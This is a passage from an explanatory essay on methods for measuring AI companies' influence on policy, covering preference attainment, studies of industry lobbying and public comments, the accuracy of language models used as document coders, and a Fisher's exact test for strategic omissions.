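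InfluenceMap's separate measure of activity would be useful for AI because it distinguishes a company that mildly opposes a bill from one that spends millions to defeat it. Deciding what counts as a good position would be difficult. InfluenceMap can judge positions against the findings of the UN's climate panel and governments' own climate plans. AI policy has no comparably accepted standard, so a company could get a low mark simply for disagreeing with the analysts about preemption.

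### Measuring who got what they wanted

Preference attainment measures how far a law moved toward a group's stated position. The researcher places the group's position, the original bill and the final law on the same scale. The score is the group's distance from the bill minus its distance from the law. Suppose 0 means no audits and 100 means strict public audits. If a company wants 20, the bill is at 80 and the law is at 50, the company's distance falls from 60 points to 30, a gain of 30.

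The fact that a company benefits from a policy change doesn't show that the company caused it. SB 53 lost its outside audits, for example, but the official analysis doesn't attribute that to any company. Even a regulator's written response to a company can be misleading evidence of influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to show a court that they considered it.

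The measure is also less reliable when companies state induced preferences, which are positions adjusted to the outcome they expect. Suppose a company wants no audits, which is 0 on the scale, but asks for 50 because it expects a compromise. If the law ends at 50, the company appears to have got everything it wanted, although the law is 50 points from its real preference. The measure works best with positions that companies took before they knew which compromise was likely.

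### What researchers have found about AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. The experts worried mostly about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

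These numbers measure how often the experts raised each channel, and an obvious channel could get more mentions than an effective one. Even so, agenda-setting came first, which is striking because most text methods compare positions on an existing bill and would miss a company that had kept a stricter bill from being written.

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analyzed responses to public consultations on European AI regulation. They found that all kinds of organizations had concerns about AI and supported some regulation, but businesses were less concerned than others and preferred looser rules. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, as one would expect if financial interests affect companies' positions.

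Omissions are much easier to spot in consultation responses than in policy papers because officials ask everyone the same questions, and a company that skips one leaves its answer blank. Respondents can still answer strategically, and "business" respondents include many firms that buy AI as well as those that build it.

For *Governance at a Crossroads*, Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025) interviewed technology executives, members of Congress and congressional staff, and analyzed 150 AI bills from the 2023–2024 Congress. They identified areas where industry and Congress were converging and others where more agreement was needed. They proposed a public-private partnership to set standards, with a market of private auditors to check compliance.

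Comparing the industry with legislators helps show which of its requests Congress was already considering. But where they agree, companies may have persuaded Congress, adapted to it, or reached the same conclusion independently. Interviewees also face little consequence for misstating their views. Carvão is a former IBM executive who advises and invests in technology companies, which gives him useful knowledge and a possible interest in the outcome.

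Tran and colleagues tested whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. From ten federal agencies, they collected 40 potential AI regulations and requests for information that had each led to some government response. They kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments after removing very short documents, duplicates from mass campaigns and some other files. They then counted the sources in each comment and used a statistical model to adjust for its length.

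Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organizations. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Trade associations cited no more research than businesses but over three times as many legal sources, so companies may leave the legal arguments to their associations.

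The study found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with evidence. It doesn't rule out that they do so in private meetings, and a regulator may trust a developer's unsupported statement about its own model more than a professor's ten references. The category also includes 709 comments from businesses of every kind, so the results may not describe OpenAI or Google.

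Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 commenters, from several kinds of organization, made 55% of all self-citations. In their discussion, the researchers nevertheless suggest that businesses refer to their own research most often, although they report that 40% of the works universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses.

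### Language models as coders

Language models can label thousands of documents in the time a person needs for a few. In a 2023 test by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than paid online workers at tasks that included identifying topics and frames. Current models are much better, but researchers still have to check a model's accuracy on their own documents and categories.

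Tran and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to find the citations in each comment. To test it, they first had four people mark 153 passages in six comments. The four agreed on where the passages were with a kappa of 0.71 and agreed perfectly on how to label them. The team then marked another 101 documents by hand and compared the model's answers with their own.

| What the model had to find | Precision | Recall |
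|---|---|---|
| Sentence containing a citation | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Link | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Footnote or reference | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Commenter's name | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Commenter's affiliation | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Precision is the share of the model's findings that were correct, and recall is the share of the real items it found. The model missed about a third of affiliations, which would have been a serious problem if the researchers had relied on it to identify businesses. But they took affiliations from official records where they could and used the text only to fill the gaps.

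For 2,714 citations that simpler rules couldn't classify, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 search for the source, choose a category and rate its own confidence. They kept the high-confidence answers, about half, and classified the rest by hand. Of the 623 kept answers they checked, 620 (99.5%) were right. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but that accuracy applies only to the easier half of the citations.

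Recall matters most in a search for omissions, because every obligation the model misses looks like one the company left out. Suppose a company mentions all 12 obligations on a list and the model has an 82% chance of finding each one, about the same as Gemini's recall for links. On average, the company would appear to omit about two obligations, and the chance of at least one false omission would be about 91%. A person should check every apparent omission against the full document.

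A model may also favor the company that made it. The risk is small when the model copies citations, but larger when it judges whether its developer's proposal is vague. Researchers can remove the companies' names, give the same documents to models from several developers, and have people decide the cases where the models disagree.

### A test for convenient omissions

If a company leaves out obligations for strategic reasons, it should omit expensive ones more often than cheap ones. For example, suppose a baseline has 12 obligations, five of them expensive for the company and seven cheap. Omitting four of the expensive ones and one of the cheap ones would fit this pattern.

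Fisher's exact test calculates how easily such a pattern could arise by chance. There are 792 ways to choose five obligations from 12, and if cost made no difference, each would be equally likely. In 35 of them, exactly four of the five omissions are expensive, and in one, all five are. The probability of a pattern at least this lopsided is 36/792, or about 0.045. This is a one-sided p-value because it counts only patterns in the suspected direction. Many researchers treat a value below 0.05 as evidence against chance.

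If another researcher reclassified one of the omitted obligations as cheap, there would be four expensive obligations and eight cheap ones, even though the proposal hadn't changed.

| | First coding | Second coding |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive obligations omitted | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 |
| Cheap obligations omitted | 1 of 7 | 2 of 8 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.045 | 0.15 |

In the second coding, 120 of the 792 possible choices are at least as lopsided as the real one, so the probability rises to about 0.15. One reasonable change in the coding has turned apparent evidence of strategy into a result that chance could easily explain.

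The result is just as sensitive to what the company writes. If the company added a sentence on one of the four expensive obligations it left out, it would omit three of five expensive obligations and one of seven cheap ones, and the p-value would again be about 0.15. Testing more companies also raises the risk of a false alarm. If five companies each omitted five obligations at random, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.045 or lower would be about 21%.

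The test also assumes that each omission is a separate decision. A company that says nothing about audits will usually say nothing about publishing them or paying the auditors either, so one decision gets counted as three. Researchers can combine closely related obligations, but that leaves fewer to count. A low p-value also shows only that omissions and costs are correlated. Expensive obligations are often the most complicated, so a company might leave them to Congress because of their complexity rather than their cost.

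Reasonable people will disagree about which obligations are expensive. A yearly audit costs a large developer little compared with its revenue, but an unfavorable published report could lose it a major customer. Someone who already knows that a company left published reports out of its proposal may be inclined to call them expensive, while the company's defenders may call them cheap. Even if both are honest, their bias can determine the result.

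Researchers therefore have to estimate what each obligation would cost each company before anyone involved reads the proposals. They should publish the estimates with a date and short reasons, then give the proposals to coders who haven't seen the estimates. Companies will probably revise their proposals for the Congress that begins in January 2027, so researchers still have time to publish estimates before the next versions appear.
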